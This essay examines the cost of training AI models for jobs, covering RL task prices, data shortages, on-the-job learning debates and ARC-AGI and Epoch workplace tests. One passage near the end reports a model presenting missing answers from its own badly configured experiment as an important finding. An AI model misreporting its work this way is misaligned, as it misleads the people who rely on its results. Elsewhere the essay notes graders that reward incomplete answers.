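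Professional work is harder still to grade, because a good professional answers questions the client didn't ask. Surge AI, a competitor of Mercor, built 50 simulated tax cases containing 1,789 files just to test how well models do this work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes one case in which a client asks which of two dates is better for selling her flat. An agent correctly concluded that she would qualify for a tax exemption on either date but did not warn her that she would stop qualifying a few months after the later one. A grader that checked only the answer to her question would have rewarded that response.

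Barber and Denain collected the following prices. The price for a copy of a simple website comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which also reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies.

| What the developer pays for | Typical cost in dollars |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | 20,000 |
| Close copy of a complex program such as Slack | 300,000 |
| One task with its grader | 200 to 2,000, rarely 20,000 |
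| Computation to train on one task | 2,400 |

The last figure comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize, a company that builds environments. It starts from xAI's price of $15 per million output tokens for its model Grok 4. An attempt at a difficult task took about 100,000 tokens, which cost $1.50. If a model is given a task five times during training and makes 64 attempts each time, the 320 attempts cost $480. Mechanize expected attempts to become five times longer within a year, which would raise the total to $2,400 per task. It concludes that developers should pay more for each task, because a badly made one wastes all that computation. Mechanize has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it.

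These prices show what a skill might cost. Suppose a model needs 2,000 tasks to learn an office job, in copies of four complex programs, and the developer pays the top of the usual range for each task:

2,000 × (2,000 + 2,400) + 4 × 300,000 = 10 million dollars

The number of tasks is a guess, and the total cost depends heavily on it. If the model could learn the job from 20 tasks, the tasks and computation would cost $88,000. The four copies would still cost $1.2 million, unless the model could learn on the real programs under supervision, as a trainee does.

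For the leading developers, such bills are small compared with what they spend on computation. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than 1 billion dollars on environments over a year, roughly a tenth of what it now spends on compute in a quarter. They put OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development in 2026 at 19 billion dollars. Management may be the harder problem. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main obstacle to making more tasks was supervising the experts and checking their work, and one worried that contractors would have a language model do the work for them.

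### How little a model learns from a reward

Reinforcement learning takes so many attempts partly because the model learns so little from each. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much information the model gets from each attempt, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

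In pre-training, the model gets new information from every token. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token can provide at most 16 bits, and it still provides about 3 once the model can guess much of the text. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model gets at most one bit, and only after the whole attempt. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and at most a millionth of a bit per token for long agent tasks, which can take a million tokens. Ord concludes that switching from pre-training to reinforcement learning reduces the information available from an hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

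Even one bit is optimistic for a hard task. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This equals 1 when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 2 per cent it is 0.14, because nearly every attempt fails and the outcome is therefore easy to predict.

Ord's count also helps explain why developers pay experts for demonstrations. A model can learn from every token of a 10,000-token demonstration, which at 3 bits per token makes 30,000 bits. A rubric with 20 independent points could supply at most 20 bits per attempt, which is more than a pass or fail grade but still very little.

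However, these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against overinterpreting them. Many of the bits in web text are worthless, such as the exact wording of a careless comment, whereas information that an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful. Ord checks his estimate for pre-training against GPT-4, whose parameters can store roughly 3 bits for each token of its training text. GPT-4 therefore had room for the information, but this doesn't show that it learned it.

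Reinforcement learning has also produced large gains despite its low information rate. Ord's best guess is that the low rate limits the range of skills a model learns more than how good it gets at each one. DeepMind's early programs reached superhuman skill at individual Atari games, but learning one game usually made it harder for a program to learn another. In pre-training, by contrast, a model picks up thousands of subjects that its developers never had in mind. Ord therefore expects models to keep improving at the tasks their developers choose, with fewer unplanned improvements at other tasks. Capable coding agents arrived soon after he wrote, so the low information rate did not stop progress. Their success is also what he would have predicted, because developers had deliberately trained models to program.

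Ord has gone further and argued that as reinforcement learning reaches its limits, most remaining progress will have to come from letting models reason for longer, which makes every use more expensive. Epoch AI has objected to this extrapolation. It accepts that the cost per use can be high at first but doubts that it will stay high, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. If so, a developer can introduce a skill that is expensive to use and wait for it to become cheap. The objection does not affect Ord's point about breadth. If skills don't spread to neighbouring tasks, the developer needs new tasks and graders for each kind of work, however cheap the model is to run.

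### Quantity, quality and coverage

Some data shortages are easier to fix with money than others. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage.

A shortage of quantity means that a developer has too little of a kind of data it already uses. Public text is the main example. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that people have published about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a 90 per cent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate excludes text too poor to train on and allows for training on the same text several times. They gave an 80 per cent chance that developers would be using the entire stock at some point between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how developers design their models. If they overtrain them fivefold, the text would run out by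 2027.

In 2022 the same group wrongly expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, which increased the estimated stock fivefold. They also found that models could read the same text several times with little loss, which increased the estimate by another factor of two to five. The newer forecast is still consistent with recent models. The largest text collections for open models contain about 40 trillion tokens, so they could grow 7.5-fold before reaching 300 trillion. If they doubled every eight months, the rate that Kandpal and Raffel cite, that would take about two years. If Patel's upper estimate of hundreds of trillions of tokens is right, some leading developers may already have reached 300 trillion.

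Developers could still make progress after that point by making models larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that larger models trained on the same text could match the gains from up to 100 times more computation before improvement levelled off. Developers can also help models learn more from each document by using the methods covered in earlier comparisons of people and models.

A shortage of quality occurs when the data cover the right skill but the work in them isn't good enough. A developer might have many spreadsheets made by students but few by experienced bankers. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Buying better examples works until the AI is as good as the best people available. After that, people or AI systems have to produce better work than any that exists, which Forethought expects to be possible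 but slower.

A shortage of coverage means that the data has no examples of a skill. A developer may have a million finished spreadsheets but no record of anyone building one, or may have no data on how to operate the machines in a particular factory. More finished spreadsheets would not fill either gap.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 public tests of AI agents with a standard list of 923 American occupations. Only 208 of the occupations had at least one task that appeared in five or more test questions. The share was highest in computing and mathematics, at 29 of 36 occupations, compared with 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Across all occupations, the tests included 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 5 per cent. Mercor sells the data that would fill these gaps, and its map is only a rough guide to where training data exists, because it covers public tests and not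 the material that developers train on in private. But a developer without a test for a task will find it hard to know whether its model can do it.

### Work that leaves no usable record

Some data exists but is private. Psychotherapists work under a duty of confidentiality, and most sessions leave only a page of notes. A developer could hire therapists to hold practice sessions with actors, and a model could learn a good deal of technique from the transcripts. But it could not learn which remarks help with depression, because the actors would only be pretending to have it. Even with recordings of real sessions, the result might take months to appear, and the patient might have recovered for some other reason.

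Closed negotiations are private for a different reason, since each side is trying to hide the least it would accept. A complete transcript contains both sides' offers, but it doesn't show whether a higher demand would have succeeded or ended the talks. To learn that, the model would need to try the alternatives, and it can try only one in a real negotiation.

Training data for obscure equipment is scarce because the events are rare. If there are only 20 old paper machines of a certain type in the world, and each develops a particular bearing fault about once in ten years, the fault occurs about twice a year. A mill owner would happily let a developer record it, but collecting 100 examples would take about 50 years. A mechanic who has seen the fault twice, however, may recognise it the third time.

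Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most valuable tasks, the web contains descriptions, commentary and advice but no record of the steps people took. He compares training a language model on this material to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the great exception, because the code is the work itself and programmers have made vast amounts of it public. No public archive comparable to GitHub exists for raising money from investors or negotiating with a rebel army.

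Reed imagines a world in which the internet had never existed, and guesses that developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to bring models to their present level at programming. That is more than the 6 billion hours that Kandpal and Raffel's method gives for writing Llama 3's text, but their method counts only typing time, not thinking time, so the guess is not absurd. Reed argues that most other kinds of work today lack training data, as programming would have without the internet.

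Reed therefore thinks better sample efficiency would not solve the problem. A model that needed only a thousandth of the data would still learn nothing about a task for which there was none. He also doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows whether customers will like a new product until someone offers it to them. So developers would have to put models to work throughout the economy and learn from the results, which is slow and expensive.

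Reed calls his essay bombastic and parts of it a guess, but his distinction between writing about a task and a record of doing it is good. He is less convincing on sample efficiency. A new saleswoman has no archive of successful deals either. She learns from her colleagues and her first twenty customers, so she generates data as she works. A model that could learn from twenty customers would have enough data within weeks of being put to work, but if it needed 20,000, a small firm might never have enough. The model would still have to make real attempts, but sample efficiency determines how many it needs. Reed's "nowhere" also includes data that companies hold but don't share, which a developer can at least offer to buy.

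### A job with fifty workers

When training data is rare, the market is often small too. Suppose a model costs 10 million dollars to train, like the one for the office job above, and saves 70,000 dollars per worker-year. By the break-even formula, F / (w − c), it has to do 143 worker-years of work to pay for itself. That takes about ten days for a job that 5,000 people do, but nearly three years for a job that 50 people do.

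A developer might accept waiting three years to recover the cost of training if the job stayed the same. But suppose new regulations or equipment change the job so much every year that the model has to learn it again. The model saves 50 × 70,000 = 3.5 million dollars a year but costs 10 million a year to train, so the developer loses 6.5 million every year. Waiting longer would not help, because the job changes again before the savings cover the cost of training.

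People have to relearn the job too, and a fair comparison includes that cost. Let m be the number of workers, L the number of years before the job changes, and h the cost of retraining one person. Let w now be what a person costs for a year and c what the model costs to do the same work. Over one version of the job, each person costs wL + h, and the model costs cL plus its share of the training, F/m. People are cheaper when

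F > m × [L × (w − c) + h]

With 50 workers, a job that changes every year and a retraining cost of 10,000 dollars per person, the right-hand side is 4 million dollars. Training the model costs 10 million, so the employer should keep the workers. If the job changes every three years, the right-hand side rises to 11 million and training the model is slightly better value. Human learning therefore keeps its economic advantage in work that few people do, that changes often and that a person can relearn quickly. The advantage is larger if the model is expensive to run, though the comparison applies only if the model can do the job.

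The example makes the severe assumption that the developer has to start again each year. If an update cost only a fifth as much as the original training, the developer would spend 2 million a year to save 3.5 million and would recover its initial outlay in the sixth year. Few investors would wait that long, but the project would no longer be hopeless. Combining many small jobs helps only if they can share some training data. Otherwise, a thousand niches with 50 workers each would need a thousand separate sets of data.

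### Ways to fill the gaps

Employers could record the work as people do it. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. The recording would cost little, since they would be working anyway. AlphaStar is evidence that imitating recorded experience can produce a skilled system. It could beat most ranked StarCraft II players after training by imitation alone on 18.5 years of human games.

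Fifty workers would produce 17 years of recordings in four months, nearly as much as the 18.5 years AlphaStar had. But AlphaStar's recordings contained nearly a million complete games, while the workers' would contain only 200 complete projects if each worker spent a month on each project. A recording also shows what a person typed and clicked but not why, which is one reason developers pay experts to explain their reasoning.

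Many employers will refuse to share recordings that could help their competitors, and Forethought observes that companies selling AI to businesses currently win customers by promising never to train on those customers' data. It suggests that a developer could pay an employer a very high price for the data or train a model that only that employer may use. Something like the second arrangement is already on sale. Foody describes companies that train an open model further on their own work, using tests and data from Mercor. An exclusive model protects the employer's secrets, but it also limits m in the formula to that company's own workers, so no other company shares the cost of training. Barber and Denain found the same trade-off in the market for environments, where exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. Neither arrangement would solve the problem for therapy sessions,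 because the secrets belong to the patients.

Models can also generate synthetic data, which in Yang and colleagues' experiments gave almost half the benefit of a much larger supply of real text. Villalobos and colleagues judged in 2024 that synthetic data reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can discard wrong answers. Forethought adds that, with current methods, training only on synthetic data often gives worse results than training on a mixture that includes some human work. Synthetic data is therefore more useful for extending a small dataset than for replacing a missing one. A model could write a thousand variations on two recorded bearing faults, but if it misunderstood the machine, all thousand would contain the same mistake.

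A model can generate its own training data by trial and error when a computer can score the results. Programs surpassed people at Go this way, and the same method produced the first models that reasoned at length about mathematics and code. Suppliers are now trying to extend it to office work. The start-up Deeptune, which Mercor bought in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. But the method depends on accurate scoring, which is difficult even for programming. Reed cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test. Two copies of a model can practise negotiating with each other, but they will become good at bargaining with copies of themselves, which may not behave like human negotiators.

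Transfer would help small niches most, because a model that already had most of the skills for a job would need to learn only the rest. Pre-training is the best evidence that this can happen. By Ord's account, GPT-3 and its successors had many abilities that their developers discovered only after the public began using them. The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees found that mathematics tasks were easy to make but did not transfer well to other abilities, and another recommended choosing tasks that draw on common skills. Forethought, which is optimistic about data in the long run, describes generalisation from reinforcement learning as still fairly limited. Reed cites Mechanize's description of its own work, in which one engineer spends about a week building an environment to correct a single failure in a leading model.

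In the niche of 50 workers, the developer's profit depends heavily on how much of the model's earlier learning transfers to the job. If the model already had nine-tenths of what it needed and training for the rest cost 1 million dollars, the developer would break even in about three and a half months. It could then retrain the model every year and still come out 2.5 million dollars ahead each year. Mercor's growth suggests that developers can't yet count on this much transfer, although some of that growth must come from developers moving into new occupations.

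## Jobs that require learning while working

The calculations so far are based on a model that learns before it starts work, apart from an occasional update, but employees usually keep learning on the job. A new bookkeeper knows how to keep books on her first day, but she spends months finding out which clients pay late, which supplier gets its invoices wrong and which of her manager's requests are really urgent. If a job requires this kind of learning, a system that can't do it falls short of human level, however good it is on the first day. This objection is more fundamental than a shortage of data, because it makes fast learning part of the performance that employers pay for.

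Suppose the bookkeeper handles 40 per cent of a full workload in her first month and improves by 10 percentage points a month until she reaches 100 per cent in her seventh. A model with fixed parameters handles 65 per cent from the start and never improves. The model does more in each of the first three months. By the end of the sixth month, each has done 3.9 months of full-time work, and after that the bookkeeper does about a third of a month's work more than the model every month. If the two cost the same, the model is the better choice for a three-month contract but much worse for a permanent job. Newer versions of the model would start at a higher level, but no developer trains a model on which of this firm's customers pay late.

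### Frozen skills

Yarrow Bouchard made the most sweeping version of the objection in late 2025, based on what it means to have a skill. When we call the professional player MaNa good at StarCraft II, we expect him to cope with an opponent who tries something nobody has seen before. He might lose the first five games, but he would work out a reply. A program with fixed parameters has only what Bouchard calls "frozen skills", and would keep losing. The program is therefore favoured in a five-game match but would lose that advantage to MaNa over a hundred games in a month.

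Bouchard then argues that current systems learn thousands of times more slowly than people. If a professional has played for 23 years, a deliberately generous assumption, AlphaStar's 60,000 years of practice come to about 2,600 times as much. (The better-supported total of 13,300 years makes it about 580 times.) The last step is that extra computation and data cannot make up for this, for five reasons:

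- Repeating the recent increase in reinforcement learning would take five times as much electricity as the world generates in a year, by a calculation of Toby Ord's.
- Models can't learn from video in the way they learn from text.
- For many kinds of work, such as psychotherapy, the training data doesn't exist.
- Work keeps changing, and a slow learner cannot keep up.
- Models barely generalise. After trillions of tokens of output, Bouchard knew of no correct and new idea that a language model had produced in any academic field.

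Some of these points are weaker now. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft largely from unlabelled video, and AI systems solved a series of open mathematical problems in 2026. Ord's figure describes one method at a larger scale, and developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computation. Missing data is a real obstacle for some work. The point about change is the most interesting, because Bouchard thinks it would hold even if models kept learning after deployment. A learner that needs 2,500 times as much experience as a person would take nearly seven years to learn what a person learns in a day.

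That calculation is for a single copy. If 2,500 copies do the same job and the developer pools their experience, they collect the required amount in one day. Pooling works well for a change that affects everyone, such as a new tax form, but it doesn't help with a change that affects only one office, because only the copy there encounters it.

Bouchard is also quick to conclude from the fixed parameters that the system can't adapt. Whether that follows depends on how much a model can learn without changing its parameters.

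### The saxophone student

Dwarkesh Patel came to a similar view in mid-2025 by trying to use models in his own work. He gave them short, self-contained writing tasks, the kind they ought to do best, and rated the results five out of ten. The lack of improvement bothered him more than the score. He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.

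Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. When he fails, the teacher improves the notes for a third student. Patel thinks nobody would learn the instrument this way, yet a user can teach a language model only by writing better instructions.

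The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replied that the teacher has more options than Patel allows. The notes can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, and the model can write programs to help itself. The teacher can also send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as many times as he likes, which no human teacher can do. Mowshowitz wrote that, given enough time, he could produce a program that made a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. He may be right, but he would then have done most of the learning himself, just as AlphaStar's developers dealt with the new maps instead of AlphaStar.

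Mowshowitz's argument works better for an example from Patel's own experience. When Patel writes an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs are bad and he rewrites them. After about four, the model has picked up his style and its suggestions become good, but it loses this when the session ends. Mowshowitz suggests saving the rewritten paragraphs and putting them at the start of every session. That should work for style, which a few pages of examples can convey.

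Mowshowitz also thinks the comparison with employees is unfair, because employers spend so much on people. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency, and many other employees take years to become worth their pay. Hardly anyone has put that much effort into fitting a model to a single role.

Patel returned to the question in December 2025, in an essay that Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do this. Patel agrees, but doubts it would be worthwhile. The model would have to be trained for the way her laboratory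 prepares slides, and she does a hundred other small things that also depend on local knowledge and change from day to day. At the lowest price that Barber and Denain found for a training task, 20 graded examples for each of these would cost $4,000 before any computation, while a colleague can explain most of them to her in ten minutes.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Patel's first essay but thought the difference was one of degree. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, he guessed that people learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. Models do this worse because they judge their own work poorly and learn less from each adjustment, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He also doubted that learning on the job was what held models back in most useful work. In mid-2025, coding agents couldn't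 match a programmer who had three hours, which is too little time for experience in the job to matter much. Coding agents have improved greatly since then with fixed parameters, which supports him on that point.

### Learning with fixed parameters

Training can produce a network that learns as it runs. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and small experiments show it most clearly. In 2022 Shivam Garg and colleagues at Stanford University trained a transformer on sequences of number problems. Each problem had a hidden list of 20 weights, w, and the prompt gave examples of the rule

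y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

Each prompt gave the network several lists of numbers x with their answers y, and the network had to predict the answer for a new x. The rule linking x to y used different weights in every prompt, so memorising them didn't help. The network trained on tens of millions of these problems. Afterwards, with its parameters fixed, it predicted answers for weights that had not appeared in training about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting such a rule. With 20 unknown weights, no general method can determine the rule with certainty from fewer than 20 examples, and the network needed only slightly more.

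So the network learned extremely slowly in training but about as fast as possible in use. A DeepMind team led by Jane Wang had found something similar for trial-and-error learning in 2016. After training on many pairs of slot machines with different odds, their network could find the better machine in an unfamiliar pair about as efficiently as algorithms designed for the purpose. Each network could learn only one narrow family of problems. A language model trains on a far wider range, because predicting a document well often requires learning its names, notation and rules from the opening pages.

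A programmer might ask a model to use her company's private library for booking parcels, which has never appeared in any training data. The library's documentation is 6,000 tokens long and contains three rules that matter: the program must open a batch before adding parcels, give weights in grams, and seal the batch before sending it.

As the model reads, it computes a set of numbers for each token and keeps them in temporary memory. When it writes new code, a part of the network called attention compares the current position with everything in that memory and draws on whatever is most relevant. To add a parcel of 2.5 kilograms, the model draws on the sentence about grams and writes 2500. Suppose it forgets to seal the batch. The library returns an error message, the message becomes part of the context, and the next version of the program seals the batch. The model has now learned to use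 the library from one reading and one mistake. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, reading the documentation takes about

2 × 49 × 10^9 × 6,000 ≈ 6 × 10^14 operations

which is less than a second's work for a chip that performs 10^15 a second.

A model that learns a software library while working is doing both learning and inference. A person who learned the library as quickly as the model did would impress her colleagues, and it makes no difference to the customer that the model was trained on millions of programs. But this example is easy, because the model had only three new facts to learn.

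### What a session leaves behind

An employee takes in far more information than a manual contains. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, someone who works eight hours a day for 250 days takes in 4 million words, or 5.3 million tokens. That is more than five times the capacity of a million-token context. Long contexts also take more computation. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a network that represents each token by 8,000 numbers uses about ten times as much computation to relate a token to a million earlier ones as it does to apply its parameters to that token. Developers reduce this computation by having the network use only some of the earlier tokens, but it may then miss one that matters.

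The temporary memory is lost when the session ends, and the next session starts from the same parameters. The loss hardly matters for the parcel library, because rereading 6,000 tokens of documentation takes little compute, but it matters more for long projects. When their context is full, coding agents use compaction, which means they write a summary and continue from it. Patel complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests recording the reason in a code comment, where the model will see it, as good programmers do for one another. This works for details that somebody recognises as important at the time, but the importance of a client's odd remark may not become clear until months later.

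Some skills come from practice rather than reading. A person can learn the rules of chess in a few minutes but needs years to play well. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve with practice. They play a complicated board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly, with the chance to learn from their mistakes. Epoch found little evidence that they learned. This result supports Patel and Bouchard more directly than anything else so far, though it comes from one game and from models that have since been replaced.

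### Notes, files and temporary parameters

Developers are trying to help models keep what they learn from one session to the next, either by saving it as text or by changing some of their parameters during use.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system of the first kind. It plays the games of ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal for itself. The agent guesses a rule, tries a few moves to check it, and records the result in files that hold confirmed rules, rejected guesses and small reusable programs. When its context fills up, it continues from these files. The system never adjusts the model's parameters on the test games, so whatever it learns about a game is in its context or in the files.

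The second method is test-time training. Given a puzzle with three worked examples, a program can rotate and recolour them to make several hundred, train a copy of the model on these for a few minutes, answer the puzzle and discard the copy. To save memory, developers usually train a small addition to the network instead of the whole network. A typical block of parameters is a grid of 8,000 by 8,000 numbers, or 64 million. The addition consists of two thin grids, 8,000 by 16 and 16 by 8,000, whose product has the same shape as the block. Together they contain 256,000 numbers, 0.4 per cent as many as the block.

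A developer could keep such an addition for each customer and update it every night. Mowshowitz thinks methods like this could already teach a model a user's preferences, though he doesn't expect them to transform what it can do. These methods solve the storage problem but don't make the model learn more from each example. A careless update can also damage skills the model already had.

Patel expects lasting learning after deployment to arrive gradually, as in-context learning did after GPT-3. He also discusses researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that copies of a model could work at different firms while the developer regularly distils what they have learned into a central model. Patel argues that a thousand copies working as consultants would learn a great deal, but the next thousand would mostly meet the same situations. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that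 the others had missed. That sounds right for general consulting skills, but what a copy learns about its own client is of little use to the other copies, and the client may forbid the developer to share it.

### Who trains the restaurant manager?

In 2025 Steven Byrnes and Greenblatt argued over whether a machine needs to learn a job the way people do. Byrnes gave the example of an AI that has to run a restaurant. He said people who expect language models to reach human level tend to describe a research project, in which they would train a model on emails and files from many successful owners or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. Human owners don't learn the trade this way. Such a project can be slow and expensive, and it may be impossible if the records don't exist. Byrnes granted that if it were always quick, cheap and possible, the difference from human learning wouldn't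 matter much.

Greenblatt agreed that the difference was real but expected it to have little effect on how fast AI develops. He argued that people would also benefit from building training material for themselves, and would do it far more if one person's learning could be copied to everyone else. Preparation that isn't worthwhile for any single restaurant owner can be worthwhile for an AI that learns once and works in many places. He also thought that running a restaurant was easy enough that a human-level AI could do it without special training, though the training might still improve its results.

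The break-even formula helps to locate the disagreement. Let F be the cost of the shared training, m the number of restaurants that use the model and s the cost of fitting it to one restaurant, including its mistakes while it finds out that the fish supplier is unreliable on Mondays. The cost per restaurant is

F/m + s

If F is $50 million and 100,000 restaurants use the model, each restaurant's share of F is $500. If s is $20,000, cutting F to a tenth saves a restaurant $450, while halving s saves it $10,000. Copying, as Greenblatt argues, makes each restaurant's share of F small. It doesn't reduce s, because s depends on how quickly the model learns on the job, and developers can't prepare it for a supplier they have never heard of. Byrnes's objection is therefore strongest when s is large. Restaurants have a lot in common, so s may well be modest for them, but it would be higher in a job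 where most of the useful knowledge is local.

Byrnes also remarked that people often do things nobody has done before, and that it is hard to say what sample efficiency means when there are no samples. Greenblatt replied that we can still ask how much a system learns from a given amount of experience compared with a person. Both are right, and what a test result shows depends on whether the test measures how well a model learns or how well it reasons about a new problem with what it already knows.

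### Unfamiliar games

Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up, from fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. Training gives a language model an enormous amount of crystallized intelligence. It is harder to tell how much fluid intelligence the model has, partly because the two overlap, since knowing many general methods helps with new problems. A person who solves a new problem adds the solution to what she knows, but a model with fixed parameters has to solve it again in the next session unless somebody saved the answer. The model therefore has to rely on fluid intelligence much more often than a person does.

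The ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency, are meant to measure that ability. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* calls this passive fluid intelligence, in contrast to the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to adapt as it plays.

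In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to memory, because the official test program discarded the model's earlier reasoning. When OpenAI kept that reasoning and turned on compaction, the score tripled. With the new settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official program.

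A stronger model shows the same effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following results from September for two setups. One carries forward only the notes the model writes, and the other preserves its reasoning. Each cost covers all the games.

| Reasoning effort | Score, notes only | Score, reasoning kept | Cost in thousands of dollars, notes only | Cost in thousands of dollars, reasoning kept |
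|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |

The model's parameters are the same throughout the table, so the 36-point difference at maximum effort comes entirely from what the model could remember. With notes only, the test also cost less to run when the model did more reasoning per move, because it finished the games in fewer moves. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who had tried the level on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize observed it expressing a game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of them.

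This is strong evidence that a trained model can learn quickly. The games were new to it, nobody explained them, and it learned from fewer actions than a typical person. Bouchard's claim that current systems cannot adapt to change on little data is wrong for problems of this kind. But games are easier to learn from because they are small, their rules don't change, and they respond at once to every move. In a job, by contrast, an employee may wait a month to find out that she has annoyed a client.

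Some of the ability may also come from practice at similar puzzles. When Google's Gemini 3 was given an ARC grid as plain digits, it called the 3s green and the 6s magenta, the colours ARC puzzles conventionally use for those digits, so its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. Frieder's best entries include models trained on this sort of task by reinforcement learning. Such practice is no different in principle from the training in Garg's experiment, but it means that success at new ARC games may not carry over to a new office.

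Costs have also fallen quickly. In late 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at about $200 a puzzle. In 2026 GPT-5.5 cost about $1.87 a puzzle on the harder ARC-AGI-2, using 40,000 to 60,000 tokens to reason about grids that people can mostly solve at a glance. Frieder reached 87 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard with four small L4 chips running for 12 hours. If an L4 rents for around 70 cents an hour, that run costs about $34, or less than 30 cents a puzzle for a set of 120. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a final winning score of 91.25 per cent on hidden puzzles, up from 24.03 per cent a year before. The best competition entry on ARC-AGI-3, which had to run offline on limited hardware, scored 72.56 per cent.

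AI models compare less well with people at *Slay the Spire*, a commercial strategy game that came out nearly a decade ago and has been written about at length. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Epoch's researchers also tried the models on the 2026 sequel, to see how much they relied on that writing. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17 per cent of its runs in the original and 35 per cent in the sequel, where the hardest setting is easier. The model clearly wasn't just repeating published advice, but the best human players win an estimated 85 per cent of runs in the original and 95 per cent in the sequel, which they had at most a few months to learn.

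### A new hire at Epoch

Office work should be a better guide to jobs than any game. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

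The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They warn that this doesn't put the models 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, because the requirements they met may be the easy ones, and Epoch would have sent every one of the results back for revision. The newer models that Epoch tested in November also fell short, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

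Two of the failures in October involved skills needed for learning while working. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low limit on answer length that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying. Greenblatt pointed to this poor ability to judge one's own work, which would hold back any system that had to learn from its own mistakes. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, where Epoch's designer made a simple one. In-context learning itself fell short here, since the model had the examples it needed and didn't pick up the pattern.

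However, the test doesn't measure how fast a model would improve, because nobody gave the models feedback or a second try. A new designer's first chart might also need revision, but her tenth probably wouldn't. To measure improvement, Epoch would have to correct the models' work for some months and compare their progress with a new employee's.

A model can also take over a task using skills it already has, without learning on the job. Hong and colleagues dropped a planned basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task.

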